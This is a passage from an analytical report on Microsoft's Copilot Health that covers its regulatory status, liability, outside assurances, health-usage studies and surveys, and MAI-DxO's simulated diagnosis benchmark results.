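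| Interpreting her result | "Your 6.3% is in the usual range for prediabetes." | Unclear: it repeats a public range but applies it to her |
| Spotting a trend | "You have walked less since May." | Wellness |
| Explaining a trend as disease | "These changes show that you are developing diabetes." | Probably a device function |
| Suggesting an appointment | "Ask your doctor when to repeat the test." | Probably left alone by the FDA |
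| Suggesting treatment | "Halve your prednisone dose." | A device function |

Microsoft's disclaimer easily fits the first and third answers but is less convincing for the others. The guidance on next steps that Microsoft promised in May goes beyond simple education.

Microsoft's launch demonstration also went beyond wellness. According to Fierce Healthcare, Copilot Health answered questions from a fictional patient with diabetes and a history of high blood pressure. When asked about her main health problems, it listed a recent heart attack, high cholesterol and, based on her lab results, "poorly controlled diabetes". Much of this could have come straight from her records, but calling her diabetes poorly controlled is a judgment about a disease, and the FDA's wellness category does not cover such judgments.

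King told Fierce Healthcare that Microsoft was not giving a "definitive diagnosis" or definitive treatment plans, but "a lot of support around those areas". The distinction makes sense medically but is weaker legally, because software that helps with a diagnosis can count as a medical device even if a doctor makes the final decision.

The disclaimer is useful evidence of Microsoft's intent, but it would not determine whether Copilot Health is regulated as a medical device. The FDA's current reluctance to regulate low-risk information tools better protects the product from regulation. Microsoft does not mention any FDA clearance or review of Copilot Health.

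Regulation would become much more likely if Copilot Health started naming new diseases from a user's readings, recommending doses, warning users about dangerous values in time for them to act, or analyzing heart traces or scans directly. Apple obtained FDA clearance in 2025 before its watch began telling people that they might have high blood pressure. Microsoft's disclaimer would also do little to prevent regulation if the company advertised that Copilot Health detects diabetes.

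*NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026), a news roundup, describes ADVOCATE, a three-year program funded by the US government to build an AI agent that gives heart patients specialist care around the clock. The program's funders want the agent to be the first autonomous one of its kind with FDA authorization, and they intend it to push the FDA to define a lasting route to approval. Microsoft does not claim that kind of role for Copilot Health.

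State rules on practicing medicine are separate from device law. The law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote that several state medical boards have begun to examine whether health AI tools practice medicine without a license. It placed Copilot Health in a "legally gray zone". The firm expects harder questions if a later version acts for users, for example by requesting prescription refills. Illinois already bars AI from providing therapy, which limits how a health assistant can discuss mental health with users there.

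### Who is liable for bad advice

If Copilot Health wrongly told a man that his chest pain was harmless, and he stayed at home and had a heart attack, he could claim that Microsoft was negligent or that the software was a defective product. He would have to show that the answer was unreasonable or the design faulty, and that he would otherwise have sought care. Microsoft would cite the disclaimer in its defense, along with any advice in the same conversation to see a doctor.

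Courts have only begun to decide how such claims work for AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenage user's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The companies later settled without a final ruling. Epstein Becker Green cited a March 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over false legal output as another early test. It expects courts to examine disclaimers on health tools more closely.

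The firm also noted that Copilot Health's terms leave users to judge whether its answers are right. Microsoft's standard agreement for consumer services requires individual arbitration for most US disputes and limits damages to about a month's fee, as far as the law allows. A court might refuse to enforce that limit in a serious injury case, but the terms would make a claim slower and less attractive to lawyers.

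The law is just as unclear for doctors who see the output. Their general duty is to act as a reasonably careful doctor would, whatever the patient brings. A doctor could be negligent for following a wrong AI summary without checking it, or for ignoring one that correctly identifies a dangerous drug interaction. No well-known ruling yet deals with a doctor's response to output from a patient's own chatbot, so it is sensible to check any important claim against the record and note the decision.

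Checking the claims will take time, and some will be false alarms. The Future of Privacy Forum gave the example of off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved. This is common and often well supported, but a language model may describe it as a mistake. The doctor would then have to explain a sound decision to a worried patient.

### What the outside assurances establish

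Microsoft presents its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a sign of safety. The standard requires an organization to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, monitor its systems and correct problems. Bonifield noted that Microsoft 365 Copilot holds it too, so the certification is not a medical credential. TechRepublic reported in June that Microsoft had published no external, peer-reviewed evidence on clinical accuracy or patient outcomes.

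The panel of more than 250 physicians deals more directly with the medical content. Microsoft says they provide clinical guidance, safety feedback and practical experience. The panel could catch bad advice that engineers would miss, but its value depends on how Microsoft chose the doctors, how many answers they reviewed, what they found, and whether they can delay a feature they consider unsafe. Microsoft has not given these details.

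Microsoft worked with AARP, which represents older Americans, as well as the National Health Council. Such groups can point out confusing wording or missing features, but consulting them doesn't test whether the product's medical answers are correct.

Copilot Health is listed in Medicare.gov's app library. According to CMS's *Medicare App Library*, developers of listed apps must verify users' identities, disclose their data sources and complete a security checklist. If an app charges a fee, they must also offer Medicare patients a trial, and Copilot Health's entry advertises a free trial. CMS's *Submit your app to the Medicare App Library* also requires AI assistants to label their answers as AI-generated and distinguish educational content from clinical advice.

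Each app also needs one of two outside reviews, and the developer chooses which. The Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit, examines clinical evidence as well as privacy, security and ease of use. The CARIN Alliance, an industry group, asks developers to sign a code of conduct on data use and to have an independent assessor confirm that they follow it. CMS describes the CARIN review as focused on data handling, with little attention to medical quality. Microsoft's entry doesn't show which review Copilot Health went through, so the listing isn't evidence that anyone has checked its medical answers.

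The CMS listing does not bring Copilot Health under HIPAA either. CMS requires HIPAA compliance only from apps that already act as health providers, insurers or their contractors, and it says the program is "not a mandate". Bloomberg Government's *Health Apps Face Privacy Problems in New CMS Ecosystem* (2025) predicted that the program's basic privacy protections would probably fall short of what consumers expect.

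Medicare's description may raise those expectations too high. On its page *Third-party apps that connect to Medicare*, Medicare tells patients that the apps will "never sell or share your data", but Microsoft's health data policy allows sharing with service providers, affiliates and some business partners. Both statements can be true only if Medicare uses "share" in a narrower sense, for example to mean giving data to outsiders for their own use. Medicare.gov also lists some apps before finishing its final checks, and Copilot Health's entry does not show whether those checks are complete.

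## What usage logs show about the health questions people ask

Microsoft has published little about the accuracy of Copilot's health answers, but it has studied in detail what people ask. In the week it announced Copilot Health, it released an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with ordinary Copilot from January 2026. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah) summarizes the results for general readers, and *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) gives the methods and full results.

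Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Microsoft AI, including Suleyman, King and others who launched Copilot Health. Their connection to the product matters little for the counts, but more for the paper's argument that the counts show needs existing health care does not meet.

### How Microsoft selected and sorted the conversations

The researchers excluded business and school accounts. Software gave each conversation a general topic, and the researchers drew a random sample from "Health and Fitness". The sample was global, with about 22% of the conversations from the United States and about 45% in English.

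This choice probably left out some conversations about mental health. The sorting software came from *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Microsoft study of all Copilot use. The software puts mental health and self-help under "Personal Growth and Wellness", a topic the 2026 researchers did not sample.

To protect users' identities, software first removed names, contact details, and government and financial account numbers. A language model then wrote a short English summary of each conversation without repeating the user's words. The researchers worked from these summaries, and Microsoft says no researcher saw the original conversations. Microsoft reviewed the project internally for privacy and did not classify it as research on human subjects.

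A second classifier placed each conversation in one of 12 categories that Microsoft's clinicians had drawn up beforehand. It also recorded whom the question was about and any symptoms or conditions the user mentioned. A language model then grouped the summaries in each category into narrower topics, such as finding a local doctor.

To check the categories, clinical scientists labelled some conversations and compared their labels with the software's. Costa-Gomes and colleagues reported "agreement" but did not say how many conversations were checked or how often the labels matched. They took the sample from conversations "available for human review" and did not explain how these differed from the ones no researcher could read.

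The error rate is therefore unknown, which matters most for small categories. If the software wrongly filed 2% of general information questions under insurance, that would add 0.8 percentage points to a category that holds only 2.7% of conversations.

### What people asked about

| Category | Share of health conversations | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 40.7% | How a medicine works, what causes a disease, nutrition |
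| Research and study | 11.6% | Literature reviews, exam preparation |
| Symptoms and concerns | 10.9% | New or recurring symptoms, test results |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% | Forms, letters, notes |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% | Meal plans, exercise, sleep |
| Conditions and care | 8.0% | Medicines, long-term illness, minor injuries |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% | Stress, coping strategies |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% | Local doctors, appointments |
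| Insurance and costs | 2.7% | Coverage, bills |
| Digital tools and fitness apps | 0.4% | Device setup, reading device data |

These ten shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to exclude the other two categories, unclassified health questions and conversations that turned out not to be about health. Microsoft did not report the size of either.

Microsoft's headline finding is that nearly one in five health conversations (18.9%) concerned personal symptoms or conditions, two categories combined. *Health Check* describes these as people asking about their own symptoms, test results and conditions. The 18.9% figure slightly overstates how many people asked about themselves, because one in seven of these conversations was on behalf of someone else, such as a child, an aging parent or a partner. Only about 80% were clearly about the user, or roughly 15% of all health conversations.

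Copilot Health personalizes its answers with the user's own records, which makes questions about other people particularly difficult. If a mother asks about her son's fever, the tool must not treat her medicines and allergies as his.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues argued that the true share of personal questions may be higher than one in five, because the classifier files unclear cases under general information. For example, a question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, could come from a curious reader or from someone who has just started taking it. The most common topic in the general information category was how specific treatments work, which fits their argument. But the classifier could also mistake general questions for personal ones, such as when a nursing student pastes in a practice case that reads like a patient's symptoms. Without an error rate, one in five is better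 read as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

Research, study and paperwork together made up 21.4% of the conversations Microsoft counts as health use, more than symptoms and conditions did.

Few conversations matched the main features of Copilot Health. Explanations of lab and imaging results made up 12.8% of the symptom category, or about 1.4% of all health conversations. Searches for a nearby doctor or clinic made up about 1.3% of all health conversations, and all questions about health devices and apps made up 0.4%. These shares may understate demand for the features, because in January anyone who wanted a blood test explained had to type or paste the results into the chat. Many people may ask more often once the assistant can retrieve the results itself.

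Questions about finding care and about insurance together came to 5.8%. The paper treats them as a sign that health systems are hard to use, which is plausible, since people rarely ask for help with things they find easy. The paper does not show whether Copilot found these users a doctor.

### Differences by device and time of day

People asked personal health questions more often on their phones than on desktop. According to Tolmachev and colleagues, questions about symptoms and about managing conditions were twice as common on mobile as on desktop, and questions about emotional wellbeing were 75% more common. Research and academic work was three times as common on desktop.

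The 2025 report analyzed a sample of 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. Health was the most common topic on mobile at every hour of the day. Across all devices, it ranked third, behind technology and work.

Personal questions also made up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 3.4% of these conversations during the day, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. The share of symptom questions also rose at night. Microsoft suggests that people turn to AI when they can't easily reach a clinician, a pharmacist or their family.

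The published figures are shares of conversations, and a share can rise without anyone asking more questions. If 34 of 1,000 daytime conversations concern emotional wellbeing, that is 3.4%. If students and office workers then log off, leaving 650 conversations at night, the same 34 make up 5.2%. Research and paperwork questions did fall as a share in the evening, so some of the rise in personal questions probably came from fewer conversations about other topics. Microsoft would need to publish hourly counts to show how much.

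OpenAI has reported a similar pattern for ChatGPT, where seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). If people sleep eight hours a night, a clinic that opens 40 hours a week is closed for almost two-thirds of their waking hours. Seven in ten is therefore close to what one would expect if people asked at a steady rate whenever they were awake, so it is not strong evidence that they ask because clinics are closed.

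The timing matters for safety whatever the reason for it. Someone who asks about chest pain at 2 a.m. can't call their family doctor to check the answer, so the assistant has to recognize when they need emergency care.

### The figure of 50 million questions a day

Microsoft cites 50 million health questions a day in its case for Copilot Health. According to *Health Check*, that figure covers Microsoft AI's consumer products, "including Bing and Copilot". It does not come from the conversation study. Bing is Microsoft's search engine, so the total probably includes ordinary web searches. If so, typing "flu symptoms" into Bing would count the same as discussing a biopsy with Copilot.

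Microsoft has not published how the 50 million divides between Copilot and Bing. The study's sample size can't be used to estimate the split, because the researchers chose how many conversations to sample. People may also search Bing for different things than they discuss with an assistant, so it would be a mistake to apply the study's percentages to the 50 million. For example, they don't establish that Copilot receives more than five million symptom questions a day.

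The figure became less clear in interviews. Suleyman told Axios that "we get 50 million queries" about health every day, which could easily be taken to mean questions to an AI assistant. King mentioned both Bing and Copilot when he gave the number to Fierce Healthcare. Microsoft AI's later essay on its health work refers only to "tens of millions" of questions a day.

The number also counts questions, not people. One worried parent might ask ten in an evening.

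### Surveys of people who ask AI about health

Surveys can measure how many people use chatbots for health questions and what they do afterwards. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March, shortly before Microsoft announced Copilot Health. It found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine.

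Other surveys found lower figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey, run with Gallup, in which one in four US adults had used AI for health information or advice. A Pew survey from October 2025, reported by PBS, found that about two in ten get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. The surveys asked different questions at different times, which may explain much of the gap. Together they suggest that between a fifth and a third of American adults use AI for health, counting every company's tools.

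In the KFF poll, 19% of all adults had used AI to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis, or about two-thirds of those who had used it for their physical health. Such explanations made up about 1.4% of health conversations in Microsoft's logs. Both figures can be right, because a person who asks about a blood test once a year and about food every week counts fully in the poll but adds only one conversation about tests to the logs each year. The poll is the better guide to how many people might want Copilot Health's explanations.

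KFF found that 13% of adults had already entered personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool. Of these people, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information. Among everyone who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Microsoft describes a similar situation in its case for Copilot Health.

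In KFF's survey, 58% of people who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who used it for mental health advice. Among all adults under 30, 21% had used AI for physical health advice and then not seen a doctor, about twice the share among older adults.

These answers don't show whether people acted on the chatbot's advice. Some of the 58% probably had an appointment already, and someone who asked for a meal plan had no reason to see a doctor. People who needed care and couldn't get it are a greater concern. About one in five users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to AI, and a similar share said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Even correct advice to see a doctor may be hard for them to act on.

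In the KFF poll, 92% of users who asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who ask a medical question often can't tell whether the answer is right.

### Whether the answers were any good

Microsoft's study examined the questions people asked, not the quality of the answers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether users sought care, how they understood the answers, or whether the information improved their decisions. Testing whether a chatbot helps people make better decisions requires an experiment with a comparison group.

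Researchers can learn more from logs if they also assess the answers. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan gave researchers their full ChatGPT histories. The researchers found 15,555 health conversations and sorted them using Microsoft's categories. They scored the answers for safety twice, once on the answer alone and once against a profile built from the user's earlier conversations. Based on the answers alone, they rated roughly one in five conversations high-risk.

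That rating is based on the text of the answers and doesn't measure how many people came to harm. It covers ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, including some with older models, so it is weak evidence about Copilot's current error rate. But it shows that Microsoft could have published a similar assessment of its own answers. The second round of scoring is especially relevant to Copilot Health because an answer that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone who has a particular illness or takes a particular medicine.

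*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* also suggests that Microsoft's percentages do not apply everywhere. In that study, symptoms and conditions together made up about a third of health conversations, compared with 18.9% in Copilot. General information was still the largest category in all four countries, at 28.3% to 48.9%. The studies used different methods and groups of users, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects differences in what people ask.

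### Use of Copilot Health itself

The conversations in Microsoft's study took place about two months before the company announced Copilot Health, so the users had not connected hospital records through it. Most of them lived outside the United States. Copilot Health's American subscribers may be older, richer, sicker or more interested in their health data than the people in the sample.

Connected records could also change the questions people ask. In January, someone like Ruth might have asked ordinary Copilot what an HbA1c of 6.3% means. With her records connected, she can ask why her own result has risen, which is harder to answer and depends more on having complete records. The insight cards would complicate any later comparison, because a rise in questions about sleep, for example, might reflect users being prompted by Microsoft's cards more than their own concerns.

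The only usage figure Microsoft gave in its May announcement was that Copilot Health had thousands of early testers. The company did not say how many had connected records, how many kept using the tool, or what they asked.

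## Microsoft's diagnosis system in simulated cases

Microsoft's published figures on how often its AI reaches the right diagnosis are for MAI-DxO, its simulated panel of doctors, not for Copilot Health. The company released a first set of results in June 2025 and a second in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Both rely on SDBench, a test of simulated cases that Microsoft designed.

### How SDBench works

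*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from a series that teaches doctors using difficult real cases. Earlier studies that used such cases usually gave a language model the whole file at once and asked for the diagnosis. In SDBench, the solver starts with only a small part of the file, so it also has to decide what to ask and when to stop.

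Each case opens with two or three sentences, such as a note that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs. The solver, who can be a doctor or an AI system, can then ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order tests, or name a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the correct diagnosis. It reveals a finding only when the solver specifically requests it. For example, the solver must request a complete blood count, because "blood work" is too vague. The Gatekeeper does not interpret results or offer hints.

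No published case includes every test a solver might order. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to such requests, so solvers could tell that they were departing from what the original doctors did. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent plausible results that fit the rest of the case, without telling solvers they were invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

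SDBench also adds up what the investigation would cost. Each round of questions counts as a $300 doctor's visit, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. This penalizes a solver that orders every available scan. The totals, which Nori and colleagues call rough approximations, leave out waiting time, discomfort and the risk of invasive tests.

A third model, the Judge, scores the solver's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct. Four means the solver named the right disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Microsoft's doctors graded 112 diagnoses to check the Judge and disagreed with its verdict on five. In four of those, they thought the verdict was too strict.

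### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO's panel consists of instructions to a single language model, which takes five roles in turn:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three likeliest diseases and updates the ranking after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate those diseases |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and for tests that could disprove it |
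| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After each discussion, the panel asks more questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It can commit only when its certainty passes a set threshold. The software then prompts the model to check whether it is sure, and whether another question or test could confirm the diagnosis or rule it out. The case ends if the model repeats its diagnosis; otherwise the investigation continues.

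Microsoft tested several versions of this process. In one, the panel sees the cost of its tests and can cancel them. In another, several panels work on the case separately and a final panel chooses among their answers. Of the most restricted versions, one can only ask questions and another must answer from the opening sentences alone.

One case shows how the roles can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before it ordered any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and MAI-DxO confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

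### A case from start to finish

Nori and colleagues printed the full transcript of one case. They ran the case on the day the journal published it, so the model could not have seen the answer in training. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Doctors had also found thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen and around her heart and blood vessels.

MAI-DxO began with three rounds of five questions each. The answers showed that the woman had become breathless over two months, was unusually thirsty and passed a lot of urine. When asked about earlier scans, the Gatekeeper reported thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta, the body's main artery.

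The panel then ranked three possibilities. IgG4-related disease, in which the immune system causes swelling and scarring in several organs, came first. The next two were Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer that can build up around the kidneys and in the bones, and lymphoma. The panel started with inexpensive blood tests, including one for IgG4, an antibody that is often raised in IgG4-related disease. Her level was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top.

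For its second round of tests, the panel ordered a tissue sample, X-rays of both legs, and a test for a mutation common in Erdheim-Chester disease. All three results fitted that disease. MAI-DxO correctly gave it as the diagnosis and repeated the answer when the software prompted it to confirm.

The Gatekeeper had invented several of these results, including the normal antibody level, the leg X-rays and the tissue's appearance under a microscope, though the mutation was in the published case. A model that has been given the answer may invent cleaner, more typical results than a real laboratory would return. The doctors who reviewed the Gatekeeper's replies checked for leaks but not for this problem. It could raise everyone's score, probably most when a solver orders the right test and the original doctors did not.

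### The first results, from 2025

In the 2025 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases correctly, compared with an average of 20% for 21 doctors. The doctors, 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, practiced in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. They spent about 12 minutes on a case, and the best got 41% right.

The AI systems worked on all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain their lead over the doctors. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers probably don't explain it either.

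The 85.5% came from the version with several panels, which used o3 and ordered tests and visits costing $7,184 per case. A single panel with no spending limit reached 81.9% for $4,735, and o3 on its own reached 78.6% for $7,850. With o3, the strongest model of the time, the single panel mainly saved money, because its small gain in accuracy over o3 alone was not statistically significant. Across the models Microsoft tried, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

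### The *Science* paper of October 2026

In the *Science* paper, Microsoft replaced o3 with newer models, let some doctors consult references, and added cases from emergency departments. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, gave the detailed figures for the journal cases:

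| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | About 22% | Not given |
| Doctors with references | About 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with cost tracking | 80.9% | $2,241 |

MAI-DxO did not get worse, although its headline score fell from 85.5% to 83%. The 85.5% came from several panels working in parallel, while the 83% appears to come from a single panel. The closest 2025 equivalent to the 83% is 81.9%.

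The cost comparison also depends on the version of MAI-DxO. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) said MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalists and chose tests with lower estimated costs. That is true of the version with cost tracking, which cost less than half as much as the doctors with references. The version that scored 83% cost about $700 more per case than those doctors. None of these figures is the price of running the AI, which Nori and colleagues put at about 15 cents a case in 2025.

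字母榜 also retold a case from the paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

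The emergency department set contained 325 patients. MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of these cases and the doctors in about 47%. The doctors did better here than on the journal cases, so the gap between them and MAI-DxO shrank from 47 percentage points to 33.

### How much the underlying model matters

TechCrunch examined how MAI-DxO performed with different models. The system performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch report.

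| Model | Alone, journal cases | With MAI-DxO, journal cases | Effect of MAI-DxO on emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% | Not given |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | Little change in accuracy or cost |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% | None: about 85% either way, at similar cost |

The choice of model affected scores more than the panel did. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more than 20 percentage points from the panel but still scored about 10 points below GPT-5 working alone. Microsoft's researchers replied that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and a spokesperson added that the panel helps balance accuracy against cost.

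This reply explains the small gain with GPT-5 on the journal cases, where the panel also saved about $3,000 per case. It explains the emergency results less well, because GPT-5.5 still got about 15% of those cases wrong and the panel improved neither accuracy nor cost. The records may have lacked the information needed to do better, but that would have to be shown.

GPT-5.5 is also an exception to the idea that stronger models gain less from the panel. It is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower without the panel, and gained about 15 points with it. Perhaps it stops investigating too early unless told to look for contrary evidence. If so, results from a short prompt may understate what the model can do, and part of the panel's benefit may come from better instructions.

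OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 cases, so the model's training data could include discussions of them. The model scored 72% without the panel, which suggests that it had not simply memorized the answers.

### Why the doctors' score rose from 20% to 36%

The doctors' figure changed mainly because Microsoft changed the rules. In 2025 it barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because they could have found the published cases and their answers. Critics could fairly object that doctors look things up at work.

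In the *Science* paper, doctors without references scored about 22%, close to the earlier 20%. Doctors who could use references, including textbooks and internet searches, scored about 36%. Access to references accounts for most of the increase from 20%, and it reduces MAI-DxO's lead from about four times the doctors' score to a little over twice.

Some of these doctors may have found the original case while searching. That would have inflated their 36% result, so it can't explain why the AI did better.

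### The missing specialists

TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, while the doctors in the study were generalists working alone. For example, a primary care doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues had made the same point in 2025, with the same example. They wrote that expecting one doctor to master all these cases is unrealistic, and asked whether AI should instead compete with a hospital-like team.

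They left that question open, and the *Science* paper did not add a comparison with specialists or teams. Its results show that MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist on unusually hard cases, but not that it beats a good hospital. Dominic King argues for the system by saying that demand for medical expertise is outgrowing supply, which is a reason to care about the comparison with generalists. A patient in a rural area may have no specialist to see, but would still need somewhere to get the scans and tissue samples that MAI-DxO orders.

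Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected to the contest itself in *AI vs doctors*, a response to the first version, arguing that AI should make good doctors better, not replace them. Microsoft's 2025 study can't show whether MAI-DxO would make doctors better, because no doctor in it worked with the system. A doctor might catch its mistakes, or might drop a correct diagnosis because the AI confidently suggested another.

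### No healthy patients

The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive. The 2025 test included no healthy patients and none with minor complaints that would go away on their own. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure false alarms or tell whether the gains would carry over to everyday illness.

This limitation matters a lot for a consumer product. Suppose 1,000 people ask about tiredness and ten of them have a serious disease. A system that finds eight of the ten would do very well on a test like SDBench. But if it also wrongly suspects serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it will alarm about 50 people needlessly. These numbers are invented, and SDBench can't be used to estimate the real ones.

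The objection applies less to the emergency cases, since they were not chosen for a teaching series. However, the South Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) described them as data on emergency admissions. If so, the patients were still much sicker than people who ask a phone app about a headache.

Simulated patients are also unusually easy to question, because the Gatekeeper answers in precise clinical language and never leaves out a medicine or misinterprets the question. Experiments with lay users test what happens when a person has to supply the facts.

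Finally, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation, which measured diagnoses, did not establish patient outcomes. Nori and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that their results did not yet establish "clinical efficacy". A correct diagnosis may come too late to help, or the disease may have no treatment. Microsoft has said it will open SDBench's scoring code and cost estimates to researchers, according to 박. Researchers could then check the scores or try other models, but they would still need real patients to measure outcomes.

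### The planned hospital study

Microsoft intends to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, to test MAI-DxO on real patients. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. Microsoft and its partners will then compare the system's recommendations with the doctors'. King told TechCrunch that the study would include urgent care as well as emergency care, and that he expected it to be the largest of its kind. 字母榜 reported that the researchers also want to know whether MAI-DxO can help with triage, or deciding how urgently a person needs care.

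This study would address gaps in the simulations by including people with minor problems, so the researchers could count false alarms, and by having patients describe their symptoms in their own words. As King described it, the study would not show whether MAI-DxO improves anyone's health, because the patients' treatment would not depend on the system. Disagreements would also be hard to judge unless the researchers followed patients long enough to learn which diagnosis was right.

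Microsoft had published no results by the end of October 2026. Google is further along at the same hospital with its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE. In a feasibility study published that month, 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat before a clinic visit, while a doctor supervised live.

### The Mayo Clinic model

Microsoft's health model with the Mayo Clinic is separate from MAI-DxO, but the two could work together because MAI-DxO can use different underlying models. Mustafa Suleyman told TechCrunch that the health model's release was planned for 2027 and that he expected very large advances. He hopes such models will predict how a patient's medical record is likely to develop, which he thinks would be extremely valuable to clinicians.

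SDBench provides no evidence about that kind of prediction because its cases already have known diagnoses. To check a forecast, researchers would have to wait months or years for an illness that may never appear.

Suleyman also expects health models to improve quickly once clinicians use them, because Microsoft can find their weaknesses in real use and correct them. If Microsoft keeps its promise not to train AI models on Copilot Health data, the training data will have to come from elsewhere.

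### What connects MAI-DxO to Copilot Health

The two projects share people and a stated direction. Bay Gross and Peter Hames, who helped write the Copilot Health launch post, also co-wrote the 2025 paper, as did King and Suleyman. They suggested in the paper that such systems might eventually make consumer tools like smartphone triage possible, if developers could first show that the tools were safe, private and cleared by regulators.

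There is no public sign that Microsoft has added any of MAI-DxO's abilities to Copilot Health. The company promised that it would do so only after clinical evaluation and with clear labels, and the hospital study that could provide one has no results yet. Microsoft's plans in October seemed aimed at clinicians. Suleyman spoke of decision-support products for them, and Microsoft moved the teams behind its medical dictation and radiology software into Microsoft AI.

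The 83% score would not apply to Copilot Health even if both used the same model. MAI-DxO reached it by ordering thousands of dollars' worth of tests per case and getting the results immediately. Copilot Health can read existing results and ask questions, but it has no documented way to order a test. The version of MAI-DxO closest to Copilot Health can only ask questions, and in the 2025 study, accuracy generally rose with spending on tests.

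MAI-DxO's questioning would be easier to transfer to Copilot Health than its test ordering. In the hand sanitizer case, one well-chosen question replaced an expensive investigation. Similar questions from Copilot Health could reveal Ruth's steroid use when her connected records omit it.

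## Experiments on chatbot advice and the people who use it

MAI-DxO questioned a simulated patient that gave precise answers to precise questions. Copilot Health's answers depend partly on what real people type, and any benefit depends on what they do with the reply. Researchers have run several experiments on such exchanges between people and chatbots, but none used Copilot Health.

### The Oxford trial

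In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to work through medical scenarios as if experiencing them at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind.

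Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got credit for naming at least one condition on that list.

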